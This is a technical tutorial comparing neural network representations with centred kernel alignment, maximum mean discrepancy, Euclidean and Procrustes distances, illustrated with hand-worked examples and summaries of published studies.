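# Comparing neural representations with centred kernel alignment, maximum mean discrepancy and Euclidean distance

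## What is compared when activations are compared

A neural network processes an input in layers, each made up of many units called neurons. For a given input, each neuron outputs one number, called its activation. A representational similarity measure is a formula that takes two sets of activations and gives a single number for how alike they are. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such formulas, distinguishes this kind of similarity from functional similarity, which concerns only what the networks output. Two networks may have similar activations but different outputs, or the reverse.

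Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between points. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of points as probability distributions, and centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of similarities between inputs. The three measures are closely related, because MMD is a Euclidean distance in a different space and CKA rescales a quantity that is a form of MMD.

### The activation matrix

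To collect activations, a researcher picks a layer, runs n inputs through the network and records the layer's output for each one. A layer with d neurons gives a vector of d numbers per input. These vectors are the rows of the activation matrix, which has n rows and d columns. Row i is the whole layer's response to input i, and column j contains neuron j's responses to all n inputs.

The choice of layer varies. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, uses the final hidden layer unless otherwise noted. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) samples eleven sites in every layer, so a model with L layers yields 11L matrices to compare with one another.

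Comparing language models also requires deciding which vectors to use, because a layer produces one for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a sentence of twenty tokens gives twenty vectors. A common solution is to keep only the vector at a single position. In the ReSi benchmark, Klabunde and colleagues use the token that feeds the final classifier, which is a special classification token in BERT and the last token of the text in SmolLM2. They also try averaging over all tokens. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a comparison of 14 language models on the same problems, uses the last input token, which is the only position that can reflect the whole input in a model that reads from left to right.

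Other researchers keep every token as its own row. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) attaches hooks, short pieces of code that copy a component's output as the model runs, to the attention and feed-forward parts of each block, so n is the number of token positions in the evaluation text. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares a fast and a slow mode of answering, and keeps only the tokens of the question, not those of the instruction, so that the two matrices stay comparable. Using tokens as rows makes n large quickly, but fifty thousand rows may come from a few hundred texts, and neighbouring tokens are far from independent because they share a context.

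Image networks raise a similar problem, because a convolutional layer outputs a grid of positions with several channels at each, and the researcher has to flatten this into a table. For 1,000 images and a 7 by 7 grid with 512 channels, the table is 1,000 by 25,088 if each number in an image's output gets its own column, or 49,000 by 512 if each position in each image gets its own row. Klabunde and colleagues point out in their survey that the second layout allows a comparison of two networks only if their grids have the same height and width, or if the researcher enlarges one grid to fit.

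### Paired and unpaired comparisons

Suppose a researcher trains the same network twice from different random starting weights and wants to know whether both runs developed the same internal organisation. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA as a way of comparing networks to answer questions such as this. The researcher runs both networks on the same 1,000 images and obtains two activation matrices. Row 12 describes the same image in both matrices, but the neurons in column 12 do not correspond, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary.

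In this paired comparison, the rows of the two matrices correspond, but the columns do not and can differ in number. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes paired comparison as the typical way to measure how far two systems agree, whether they are networks, brains or people. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) reports both CKA and the cosine between raw activation vectors for image models of equal width. When the models differ in width, the raw cosine is not directly defined, so only CKA can be used.

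Rows can also be paired by translation. *From FusHa to Folk* (2026) compares an encoder for standard Arabic with one for a dialect, using parallel sentences to pair the rows. How well the rows correspond then depends on the translations as well as the models.

Now suppose that a team wants to train a language model further to answer medical questions. It has 200 such questions and several candidate training sets, each with many thousands of examples, and wants to know which set produces activations most like those of the questions. The columns of the activation matrices match exactly, since they are the same neurons of the same model. But the rows of one matrix do not correspond to particular rows of another, and the matrices will usually have different numbers of rows. Choosing training data therefore requires an unpaired comparison.

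*Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025) defines the task as using a small sample from a target distribution to find the k examples in a much larger raw pool that best match the target. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, asks which source data should adapt a language model to strings that encode molecules, proteins or genomes. Whether a close match in activations predicts a gain from training is a separate empirical question.

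Shuffling the rows or columns of one activation matrix should affect paired and unpaired comparisons differently. In a paired comparison, shuffling the rows of one matrix might match image 1 with image 734. This destroys the correspondence between the matrices, so it should change the score, but reordering one network's neurons (the columns) should not. In an unpaired comparison, row order carries no information and should not affect the score, but reordering the neurons for only one of the two datasets makes the comparison invalid.

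CKA relies on matching rows, so it cannot directly compare two unrelated datasets. If both contain 500 examples, the formula will still return a number, but that number depends on the arbitrary order in which the examples were stored. When the points are activation vectors, MMD requires shared columns instead of matching rows.

### Kernels and Gram matrices

*Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) divides existing methods for comparing networks whose columns do not match into two broad groups. Some look for a mapping that aligns the neurons of one network with those of the other. Others do not align neurons and instead measure, within each network separately, how similar every input is to every other input. CKA belongs to the second group and uses a kernel to measure this similarity.

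As an example small enough to check by hand, let X be the matrix with rows (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1). Each row contains the activations of two neurons on one of four inputs. As points in the plane, the rows form a square centred at the origin, with its corners on the axes.

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that scores the similarity of two activation vectors and equals an inner product in some feature space. An inner product, or dot product, multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A feature space is whatever space the vectors land in after a transformation φ, so that k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y). The linear kernel applies no transformation:

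k(x, y) = x·y

A less trivial case is the squared dot product (x·y)², which Sweeney uses to compare activations. For two neurons it equals the ordinary dot product after φ has turned (x₁, x₂) into the three numbers (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). The kernel gives the result without anyone having to write those three numbers down. That convenience becomes a necessity with the Gaussian kernel, also known as the radial basis function or RBF kernel, because its feature space has infinitely many dimensions:

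k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²))

Here ‖x − y‖ is the Euclidean distance between the two vectors. The kernel equals 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ is a constant that sets how far apart two points can be and still count as similar, so a very small σ makes each point similar only to itself and a very large σ makes all points look the same. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between examples, so that it scales with the spread of the data. They found that the Gaussian and linear kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and used the linear kernel by default.

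The Gram matrix is the n by n table of kernel values between all pairs of inputs. For the linear kernel it is XXᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. In the example, each input has a kernel value of 1 with itself, −1 with the input opposite and 0 with its two neighbours. The size of the table depends only on the number of inputs, so layers of different widths can be compared. If one network has 768 neurons in a layer and another has 4,096, a test on 1,000 inputs gives two Gram matrices of 1,000 by 1,000, and their entries correspond one to one. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) applies the same approach across languages. It builds one Gram matrix per language and uses the similarity between these matrices as one of five candidate predictors of transfer between African languages.

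### Centring

Linear kernel values depend on where the origin lies. Add 5 to the first neuron's output for every input, and the rows (1,0) and (−1,0) become (6,0) and (4,0). Their dot product jumps from −1 to 24, though nothing about the arrangement of the four points has changed. Centring removes this effect by subtracting from each column its own mean. In matrix form the operation is multiplication by

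H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. With n = 4, H has 0.75 on the diagonal and −0.25 everywhere else. The columns of X already average zero, so HX = X.

*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* centres the activations, while *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* centres the Gram matrix K by computing HKH. The choice makes no difference for the linear kernel, because (HX)(HX)ᵀ = HXXᵀH. For the Gaussian kernel, only HKH is practical, because it subtracts the mean in feature space without requiring the coordinates there, which nobody can list.

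Centring suits paired comparisons, where a constant offset in a neuron's output is usually of no interest. In unpaired comparisons, it can discard useful information. Centring two datasets separately moves both averages to zero, which removes any difference between the averages, and that difference may be what distinguishes the datasets.

### Invariance

A measure is invariant to a change if the change leaves its value the same. The formal definition in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues lets the two matrices undergo different changes of the same type. For example, a rotation-invariant measure must keep the same value even if one network's activations are rotated by 30 degrees and the other's by 70. This requirement is sensible when the matrices' columns do not match. When the columns do match, as in an unpaired comparison, it is reasonable to require only that the score stay the same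 when both datasets undergo the same rotation.

It is debatable which changes to the activations a similarity measure should ignore. Kornblith and colleagues want the measure to be invariant to orthogonal transformations (rotations, reflections and reorderings of neurons) and to isotropic scaling, which multiplies every activation by the same positive number. They reject invariance to all invertible linear transformations, which can also stretch some directions more than others. There is a decent case for this broader invariance, since the next layer's weights can undo any such stretch and leave the network's output unchanged. But they prove that a measure with this invariance gives the same score to every full-rank activation matrix with at least as many neurons as inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 neurons, it generally could not tell any two layers apart. They add that the scale of different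 directions carries information, because training is sensitive to it.

Even a rotation can change what a representation means. The survey mentions word embeddings with interpretable axes, such as one from "bright" to "dark", where a rotation would mix up the meanings. Preprocessing also builds in assumptions about which differences matter, sometimes without much notice. Two measures in the ReSi benchmark centre the columns and then rotate one matrix to match the other as closely as possible. They differ only in whether they first rescale each matrix to the same overall size. On one graph network, Klabunde and colleagues found that the version with rescaling tracked differences in the models' outputs fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.63, compared with −0.18 for the version without it.

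### Similarity scores and distances

A similarity score increases as two things become more alike. CKA, for instance, runs from 0 to 1, where 0 is the least similar. A distance decreases instead, and reaches 0 when the two things are the same. A distance in the strict sense, called a metric, must also be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, which means that going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. Neither CKA nor 1 − CKA is a metric.

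Every kernel, though it is a similarity, comes with a distance in its feature space:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² = k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y)

For the linear kernel and the opposite rows (1,0) and (−1,0), this gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, which is the square of the ordinary distance, 2. For the Gaussian kernel, the right-hand side never exceeds 2, however far apart the points are.

The simplest altered copy of X is 3X, in which every activation is three times as large. The points keep their arrangement and their mean, (0,0), but all distances between them triple. The median distance is √2 (about 1.41) in X and 3√2 (about 4.24) in 3X. The table gives the Gram matrix entries for both, taking the Gaussian bandwidth first from X and then from 3X.

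| Pair of rows | Linear, X | Linear, 3X | Gaussian, X (σ = 1.41) | Gaussian, 3X (σ = 1.41) | Gaussian, 3X (σ = 4.24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A row with itself | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite rows | −1 | −9 | 0.37 | 0.0001 | 0.37 |
| Neighbouring rows | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.61 |

With the bandwidth used for X, the Gaussian kernel gives almost zero similarity between different inputs in 3X. If the bandwidth instead scales with the data, the Gram matrix is the same for 3X as for X. Most researchers would want the matrix to stay the same when X and 3X come from two networks run on the same four inputs, because the overall scale of a layer's activations has little to do with how the layer organises its inputs. But if X and 3X come from one network run on two datasets, the tripling is a real difference between the datasets, and choosing a separate bandwidth for each would hide it.

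## Euclidean distance between activations

The Euclidean distance between two activation vectors, ‖x − y‖, is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. An activation matrix holds many vectors, so a researcher has to choose which pairs to measure and how to combine the results. If the comparison is paired, the natural choice is to measure the distance between matching rows. If it is unpaired, researchers compare either the averages of the two datasets or individual points across them.

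### Distance between paired activations

For two activation matrices of the same shape, the Frobenius distance adds up the squared distances between matching rows and takes the square root:

‖X − Y‖ = √(Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖²)

The Frobenius distance treats each matrix as one long vector of n × d numbers. Between X and 3X, each of the four rows moves by 2 units, for example from (1,0) to (3,0). The squared distances add up to 16, so the Frobenius distance is 4. It grows roughly with the square root of the number of rows, so 100 times as many similar inputs would make it about 10 times larger.

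The formula subtracts each neuron's activations in one matrix from those of the same-numbered neuron in the other, so it makes sense only if same-numbered neurons have the same role in both. That is roughly true of a model and its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) starts from the model's existing weights and usually changes them little. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) relies on this to compare 33 fine-tuned language models with their originals. It subtracts the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, then averages the differences at each position.

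Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, the average differences revealed its subject. One model had learned to prefer cats by training on number sequences, and its difference vector decoded to words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". A language model with access to such results identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models. Euclidean distance discards this information because it measures the length of the difference vector and not its direction. Two fine-tuned models can be equally far from the original in completely different directions.

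### Distance between two datasets

The centroid of a dataset is the average of its activation vectors, and the centroid distance is the Euclidean distance between two centroids. X and 3X have the same mean, so their centroid distance is 0, even though every point of X is at least 2 units from every point of 3X.

The centroid distance can be 0 even when two sets of activations are distributed differently. Suppose a single neuron outputs 4, 5, 5 and 6 on four texts from one dataset, and 0, 0, 10 and 10 on four texts from another. Both averages are 5, so the centroid distance is 0, although the neuron barely varies in the first dataset and splits the second into two groups. A unit in the next layer that responds only when this neuron exceeds 8 would respond to half of the texts in the second dataset and none in the first. With thousands of neurons, the averages will rarely match exactly (in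 small samples they differ even when both samples come from the same source), but the centroid distance still does not measure spread, clusters or correlations between neurons.

An alternative is to measure the distance from every point of one dataset to every point of the other and take the mean. This does respond to spread, but in an awkward way. For squared distances, the mean splits exactly into separate parts:

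mean of ‖x − y‖² = (centroid distance)² + spread of X + spread of Y

where the spread of a dataset is the mean squared distance of its points from their own centroid. For X and 3X this gives 0 + 1 + 9 = 10. The trouble is that a dataset is not at distance 0 from itself. The mean squared distance between X and an exact copy of X is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, whereas between X and a dataset of four identical points at the origin it is only 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. A team looking for training data that resembles X would therefore prefer the same point repeated four times to a perfect match. Subtracting the typical distances within each dataset removes this problem, and MMD makes a correction of this kind with kernel values.

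Nearest-neighbour distance also avoids the problem. For each point of the first dataset, the researcher finds the closest point of the second, then averages these distances. An exact copy now scores 0, and X and 3X score 2. However, the result depends on the direction of the comparison. If the second dataset consists of X plus one stray point at (10,0), the average from X to the second dataset is 0, since every point of X has an exact match. In the other direction, the stray point is 9 units from its nearest neighbour, so the average over the five points is 1.8. Measuring from the target to a candidate training set therefore shows whether the candidate covers the target, but does not penalise irrelevant material in the candidate. Larger candidates also have an advantage, because more points make a close match more likely.

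Averaging hides how the distances vary. *RADAR* (2026), a method for choosing training data, instead looks at the paths that samples take through the layers of a model with fixed weights. It compares the distributions of angles and relative distances between these paths, both within each dataset and across the two.

### Cosine distance

Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 0 for vectors in the same direction to 2 for vectors in opposite directions, and does not depend on their lengths. For example, the vectors (1,0) and (3,0) have a Euclidean distance of 2 but a cosine distance of 0.

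For vectors of length 1, the two distances carry the same information:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2 − 2cos(u, v)

When activation vectors are scaled to unit length, their squared Euclidean distance is twice their cosine distance, so both measures rank pairs of vectors in the same order. The choice between them therefore depends on whether the comparison should take the vectors' original lengths into account.

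In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token has a running vector called the residual stream, and every block of the network adds its output to this vector. Many models apply RMSNorm before a block reads the vector. *QuaRot* (2024) describes RMSNorm as dividing the vector by its norm, so the block receives only the direction. This gives some reason to ignore length when comparing activations. Length still has an effect, however, because the block adds its output to the original vector rather than the normalised one, and the same addition changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

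Neither distance solves the problem of comparing separate networks, because cosine similarity also multiplies neuron 12 by neuron 12.

### Why raw distances fail between separately trained networks

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest counterexample, two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons. Swapping the columns of X gives a matrix with rows (0,1), (0,−1), (1,0) and (−1,0). Its Frobenius distance from X is √8, or about 2.83, although only the order of the neurons has changed.

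Reordering is only part of the difficulty, because the axes themselves can be arbitrary. Consider a simplified transformer block

F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x)

where W_in and W_out are weight matrices and σ is a nonlinear function. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows how to rotate its activations without changing what it computes. Let Q be any orthogonal matrix, which means that QᵀQ = I. Replace x by Qx, W_in by W_in Qᵀ and W_out by QW_out. The first multiplication now gives W_in QᵀQx = W_in x, so σ receives the same numbers as before. The block outputs QF(x), and adding this to the residual stream gives Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x)). The whole stream is rotated by Q, and the next block's weights can absorb the rotation in the same way.

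RMSNorm preserves the rotation symmetry because rotating a vector doesn't change its length, provided that any learned rescaling has first been moved into the neighbouring weights. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average over all neurons, so it treats the direction in which every neuron has the same value differently from the others. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that this subtraction can be moved into the weights too, which restores the symmetry. The same symmetry also allows a wider network to compute exactly the same function as a narrower one.

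Two transformers can therefore give identical outputs for every input while the Frobenius distance between their residual streams is anywhere from 0 to 2‖X‖. The distance is largest when one residual stream is X and the other is −X. In the example, this distance is 4, the same as the distance between X and 3X.

*Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* reports this mismatch between two image transformers with the same architecture and width but different pre-training data. CKA between corresponding layers was high, but the cosine similarity between their raw activations was extremely low. A rotation estimated from 100 samples raised the cosine similarity substantially and kept CKA high, so much of the apparent disagreement was a difference in axes.

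### The orthogonal Procrustes distance

The natural fix is to rotate one matrix to match the other as closely as possible before measuring the distance. For matrices X and Y with centred columns, the orthogonal Procrustes distance is the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q, which include reflections and reorderings of the columns.

There is no need to search through the rotations. Expanding the square gives

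‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 Tr(XᵀYQ)

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Q leaves the first two terms alone, so the best choice makes the trace as large as possible. The matrix XᵀY contains the inner product of each neuron in the first network with each neuron in the second. Its singular value decomposition, XᵀY = USVᵀ, separates it into two orthogonal matrices U and V and a diagonal matrix S of non-negative stretching factors, the singular values. The trace is largest when Q = VUᵀ, and it then equals the sum of the singular values. This sum is the nuclear norm, written ‖XᵀY‖*, so

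squared Procrustes distance = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*

The best rotation turns the second cloud of points as a rigid object, without stretching it, so that its points are as close as possible overall to their partners in the first. For Y = 3X, the two squared norms are 4 and 36 and the singular values are 6 and 6, so the squared distance is 4 + 36 − 2(6 + 6) = 16 and the distance is 4. Rotation does not reduce the distance here because the clouds already have the same orientation and differ only in size.

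| Matrix compared with X | Centroid distance | Frobenius distance | After the best reordering | After the best rotation (Procrustes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3X | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| X with its columns swapped | 0 | 2.83 | 0 | 0 |
| −X | 0 | 4 | 2.83 | 0 |

Williams and colleagues also define a stricter measure, shown in the reordering column, which requires each neuron to match a single neuron in the other network. It suits questions about individual neurons. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) extends it to layers with different numbers of neurons.

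The nuclear-norm formula for Procrustes distance works for layers of different widths. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* shows that it gives the same result as padding the narrower matrix with columns of zeros. The paper also proves that the distance can be computed from the two centred linear Gram matrices alone, which connects measures that align neurons with measures that compare tables of similarities. The Procrustes distance between two networks is 0 exactly when every pair of inputs is the same Euclidean distance apart in both.

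Williams and colleagues also prove that the Procrustes distance is a metric. It therefore satisfies the triangle inequality, which is useful for clustering many networks because two networks that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. If the distance allowed any linear map instead of a rotation, as ordinary regression does, it would not even be symmetric, because predicting X from Y can work better than predicting Y from X.

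Published values can be on different scales. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, divide each centred matrix by its Frobenius norm before reporting the squared distance, which therefore lies between 0 and 2. This puts X and 3X at distance 0. They describe the measure as a classical baseline that researchers often overlook, and it performed consistently well in their tests against differences in behaviour.

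A rotation cannot remove every difference that a researcher might consider superficial. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) says that superposition, in which a network encodes several features in overlapping directions, can distort standard alignment measures. If two networks encode the same features with different amounts of overlap, the angles between the features differ, and a rotation cannot remove that difference because it preserves angles.

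### Networks that generalise and networks that memorise

*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018), published before CKA was introduced, reports an experiment that shows what raw distances can miss. The researchers trained groups of five image networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One group learned the true labels, while the other had to memorise randomly shuffled labels, which were the same for all five networks. All the networks had the same 11 convolutional layers and trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data), reaching a training loss near zero.

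Morcos and colleagues expected networks that generalise to resemble each other more than networks that memorise. They tested this with a version of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for a weighted sum of neurons in each of two layers such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then looks for further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If ρᵢ is the correlation of pair i, their distance is

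1 − Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ

where the weights αᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for sums that account for more of the first layer's activations. For each filter in a convolutional layer, they averaged the activations over all positions in the image.

In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar. In later layers, the generalising networks were considerably closer to each other than the memorising ones were. The memorising networks were no closer to each other than to networks trained on the true labels. Morcos and colleagues repeated the comparison with cosine and Euclidean distance, and neither showed this difference between the groups.

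They found the same contrast when they varied network width from a quarter to seven times the default. As width increased, the CCA distance between trained networks fell from about 0.47 to 0.28, while the distance between untrained networks fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63. Cosine and Euclidean distance again showed no relationship with width.

Their explanation is that each network learned a different linear transformation of a similar solution. The results fit this explanation, but they do not show that the networks differed only by a rotation. CCA also ignores stretching, and without the Procrustes distance the experiment cannot distinguish a rotation from a transformation that also stretches. The groups were also small, and the ten pairs in each group come from the same five networks.

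Morcos and colleagues also used the raw distances where the neurons do correspond. They trained recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time, and compared each layer during training with the same layer at the end. Both cosine and Euclidean distance showed the earlier layers settling before the later ones, as CCA did, but the distances were substantially noisier than CCA.

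## Maximum mean discrepancy between sets of activations

The centroid distance between X and 3X is 0, but other averages differ. For example, the average squared length of an activation vector is 1 in X and 9 in 3X. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) generalises this comparison to a chosen collection of functions. It is the largest difference between the two datasets in the average value of any function in the collection.

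### The witness function

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, treat each dataset as a sample from a probability distribution. For two distributions P and Q, they define

MMD(P, Q) = sup ( E f(x) − E f(y) ) over all functions f in F

where x is a random point from P, y is a random point from Q, and E is the average over such points. The symbol sup stands for the largest value that the functions in the collection F can reach.

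MMD depends heavily on the choice of F. If the functions in F could be any size, multiplying one by 100 would make the difference in means 100 times larger. A very flexible function could also equal 1 at every activation vector in one sample and 0 at every vector in the other, even if both samples came from the same source. Gretton and colleagues therefore want F to be rich enough that MMD is 0 only when P and Q are equal, but restricted enough that estimates from samples quickly approach the true value.

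They use the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This is the space of functions that are linear in the kernel's feature space, so each has the form

f(t) = w·φ(t)

for some vector of weights w. The unit ball contains the functions whose weight vector has length at most 1. For the linear kernel, these are weighted sums of neurons whose squared weights add up to at most 1. For the Gaussian kernel, they are smooth curved functions. A function that rises and falls sharply over a short distance needs large weights, so the unit ball includes it only in a scaled-down form.

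The function that gives the largest difference is called the witness function. Gretton and colleagues illustrate it with a normal distribution and a Laplace distribution that have the same mean and variance, so neither statistic can distinguish them. Using 20,000 samples and a Gaussian kernel, they found that the witness function was negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace distribution has the higher density, and positive in between.

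Other choices of F give other well-known distances. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2008), an earlier version of the work, shows that the earth mover's distance has the same form. This distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, is the least work needed to move one distribution's mass onto the other. The paper also notes that a classifier trained to tell the two samples apart can replace the witness function. With a kernel, the best function has an exact formula, so no training is needed.

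### The kernel mean embedding

The formula takes only a few steps. For a function f(t) = w·φ(t), the average over P is

E f(x) = E [w·φ(x)] = w·μ_P, where μ_P = E φ(x)

The vector μ_P is the kernel mean embedding of P, the average position of its points in feature space. Subtracting the same expression for Q gives

E f(x) − E f(y) = w·(μ_P − μ_Q)

If w has length at most 1, this dot product is largest when w has length 1 and points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q. It then equals the length of that vector, so

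MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖

MMD is therefore a centroid distance in feature space.

The average of a set of feature vectors can capture a whole distribution. Gretton and colleagues discuss the simple case of finitely many possible values. Suppose each point is one of three tokens, and φ turns a token into a vector with a 1 in that token's position and 0 elsewhere. The average of these vectors is the list of token frequencies, which describes the distribution completely. If the frequencies are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in one text and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) in another, the squared MMD is 0.3² + 0² + 0.3² = 0.18. With the Gaussian kernel, which has infinitely many features, the average also completely describes a distribution of continuous activations.

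Expanding the square expresses MMD in terms of kernel values:

‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² = μ_P·μ_P + μ_Q·μ_Q − 2μ_P·μ_Q

If x′ is a second, independent point from P, then μ_P·μ_P is the average of φ(x)·φ(x′), which is the average of k(x, x′). Treating the other two terms in the same way gives

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2E k(x, y)

The first two terms are the average similarities within each distribution, and the last is twice the average similarity between them.

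### X and 3X

We use the Gaussian kernel k = exp(−d²/4), where d is the distance between two rows. Its bandwidth is √2, the median distance between rows of X. For now, we treat the four rows of each matrix as the whole distribution, each with probability 1/4.

X has 16 ordered pairs of rows. Four pair a row with itself (kernel value 1), four pair opposite rows (0.368) and eight pair neighbours (0.607), so the average is 0.645. In 3X the corresponding values are 1, 0.0001 and 0.011, with an average of 0.256. Between the datasets, each row of X has squared distances of 4, 10, 10 and 16 to the rows of 3X. The kernel values are 0.368, 0.082, 0.082 and 0.018, and they average 0.138. Therefore

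MMD² = 0.645 + 0.256 − 0.275 = 0.626

and MMD is 0.791, even though the two means coincide.

The witness function shows where the two datasets differ. Up to a scaling factor, its value at any point t is the average kernel value between t and the rows of X, minus the average between t and the rows of 3X. It peaks at 0.673 at the origin and falls below zero about 2.5 units out along each axis. Its value is 0.508 at every row of X and −0.118 at every row of 3X, so its averages over the two datasets differ by 0.508 + 0.118 = 0.626, which is MMD². Dividing the function by 0.791, the length of its weight vector, brings it into the unit ball, and the difference becomes 0.791, which is MMD.

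The witness function gives a number for any activation vector, so a researcher can also apply it to individual texts to see which contribute most to the difference between two datasets. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (2021) describes the function as a weighted sum of kernel values at a set of basis points. In standard MMD, the basis points are the samples used to compute the two averages.

MMD can also be pictured by replacing each activation vector with a small Gaussian bump and averaging each dataset's bumps into a smooth surface. Gretton and colleagues show that the squared difference between two such surfaces, added up over the whole space, is a special case of squared MMD. The bandwidth sets the width of the bumps, and so how much detail the comparison keeps. The surfaces do not have to estimate the true densities accurately, which would require an enormous number of samples in a layer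 with thousands of neurons. In Gretton and colleagues' experiments, MMD performed well even when the data had far more dimensions than samples.

### Two estimates from samples

In practice, the rows of an activation matrix are only a sample from a larger distribution. With n rows xᵢ in one dataset and m rows yⱼ in the other, the simplest estimate replaces each average in the formula with an average over the rows:

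MMD²_b = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

This estimate is the squared distance between the two sample centroids in feature space, so it is never negative. It is biased upwards because the first two sums also compare each row with itself, which for the Gaussian kernel always gives 1, the highest possible value. If both samples have n rows and come from the same distribution, the expected value of the estimate is (2/n)(1 − E k(x, x′)), although the true value is 0.

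The unbiased estimate leaves out the self-comparisons:

MMD²_u = 1/(n(n−1)) Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(m(m−1)) Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) describes this as the unbiased estimate with the smallest variance. With the rows of X and 3X as samples, it gives 0.527 + 0.007 − 0.275 = 0.259, less than half the biased value. The gap is large because each dataset has only four rows, and it shrinks as the samples grow.

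The unbiased estimate can be negative. Comparing X with an exact copy of itself gives 0.527 + 0.527 − 1.290 = −0.237, whereas the biased estimate gives 0. This case is extreme because two independent samples would rarely match exactly, but small negative values are normal when two distributions are equal. They can't be interpreted as distances and mean only that the samples show no sign of a difference. To judge whether a positive value is more than chance, researchers usually compare it with the values they get after shuffling rows between the datasets.

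When n = m, Gretton and colleagues also give a slightly simpler unbiased formula that omits the terms k(xᵢ, yᵢ), where the row numbers match. These terms hardly matter in large samples, but in small ones omitting them makes the result depend on the order of the rows, which carries no information in an unpaired comparison. For X and 3X, the formula gives 0.413 if each row of X has the same number as its enlarged copy in 3X, and 0.180 if it has the same number as the opposite row.

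All of these estimates need a kernel value for every pair of rows, so computing time grows with the square of the total number of rows. Gretton and colleagues also offer a version whose computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows, but it is less precise for the same amount of data.

### What each kernel can detect

With the linear kernel, the mean embedding is the ordinary centroid, and MMD is exactly the centroid distance. The degree-2 polynomial kernel (x·y + 1)² has more features, as its expansion shows:

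(x·y + 1)² = 1 + 2x·y + (x·y)²

The middle term compares the activations themselves, and the last compares the products of every pair of neurons' activations. The squared MMD is therefore twice the squared distance between the centroids, plus the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two second-moment matrices, where entry (i, j) is the average product of the activations of neurons i and j. If the kernel is (x·y)², without the added 1, only the second-moment term remains, so the MMD between a dataset and the same dataset with every activation negated is 0.

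The table gives the squared MMD between X and three altered copies, again treating each matrix's rows as one distribution. Values can be compared only within a column, because each kernel has its own scale.

| Dataset compared with X | Linear | Degree-2 polynomial | Gaussian (σ = 1.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X with 5 added to the first neuron | 25 | 675 | 1.27 |
| 3X | 0 | 32 | 0.626 |
| X rotated by 45 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0.0008 |

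The rotated copy has its corners at (±0.71, ±0.71). It has the same mean and second moments as X, so neither the linear nor the polynomial kernel can distinguish the two. Gretton and colleagues make the same point about distributions with equal mean and variance but different kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are.

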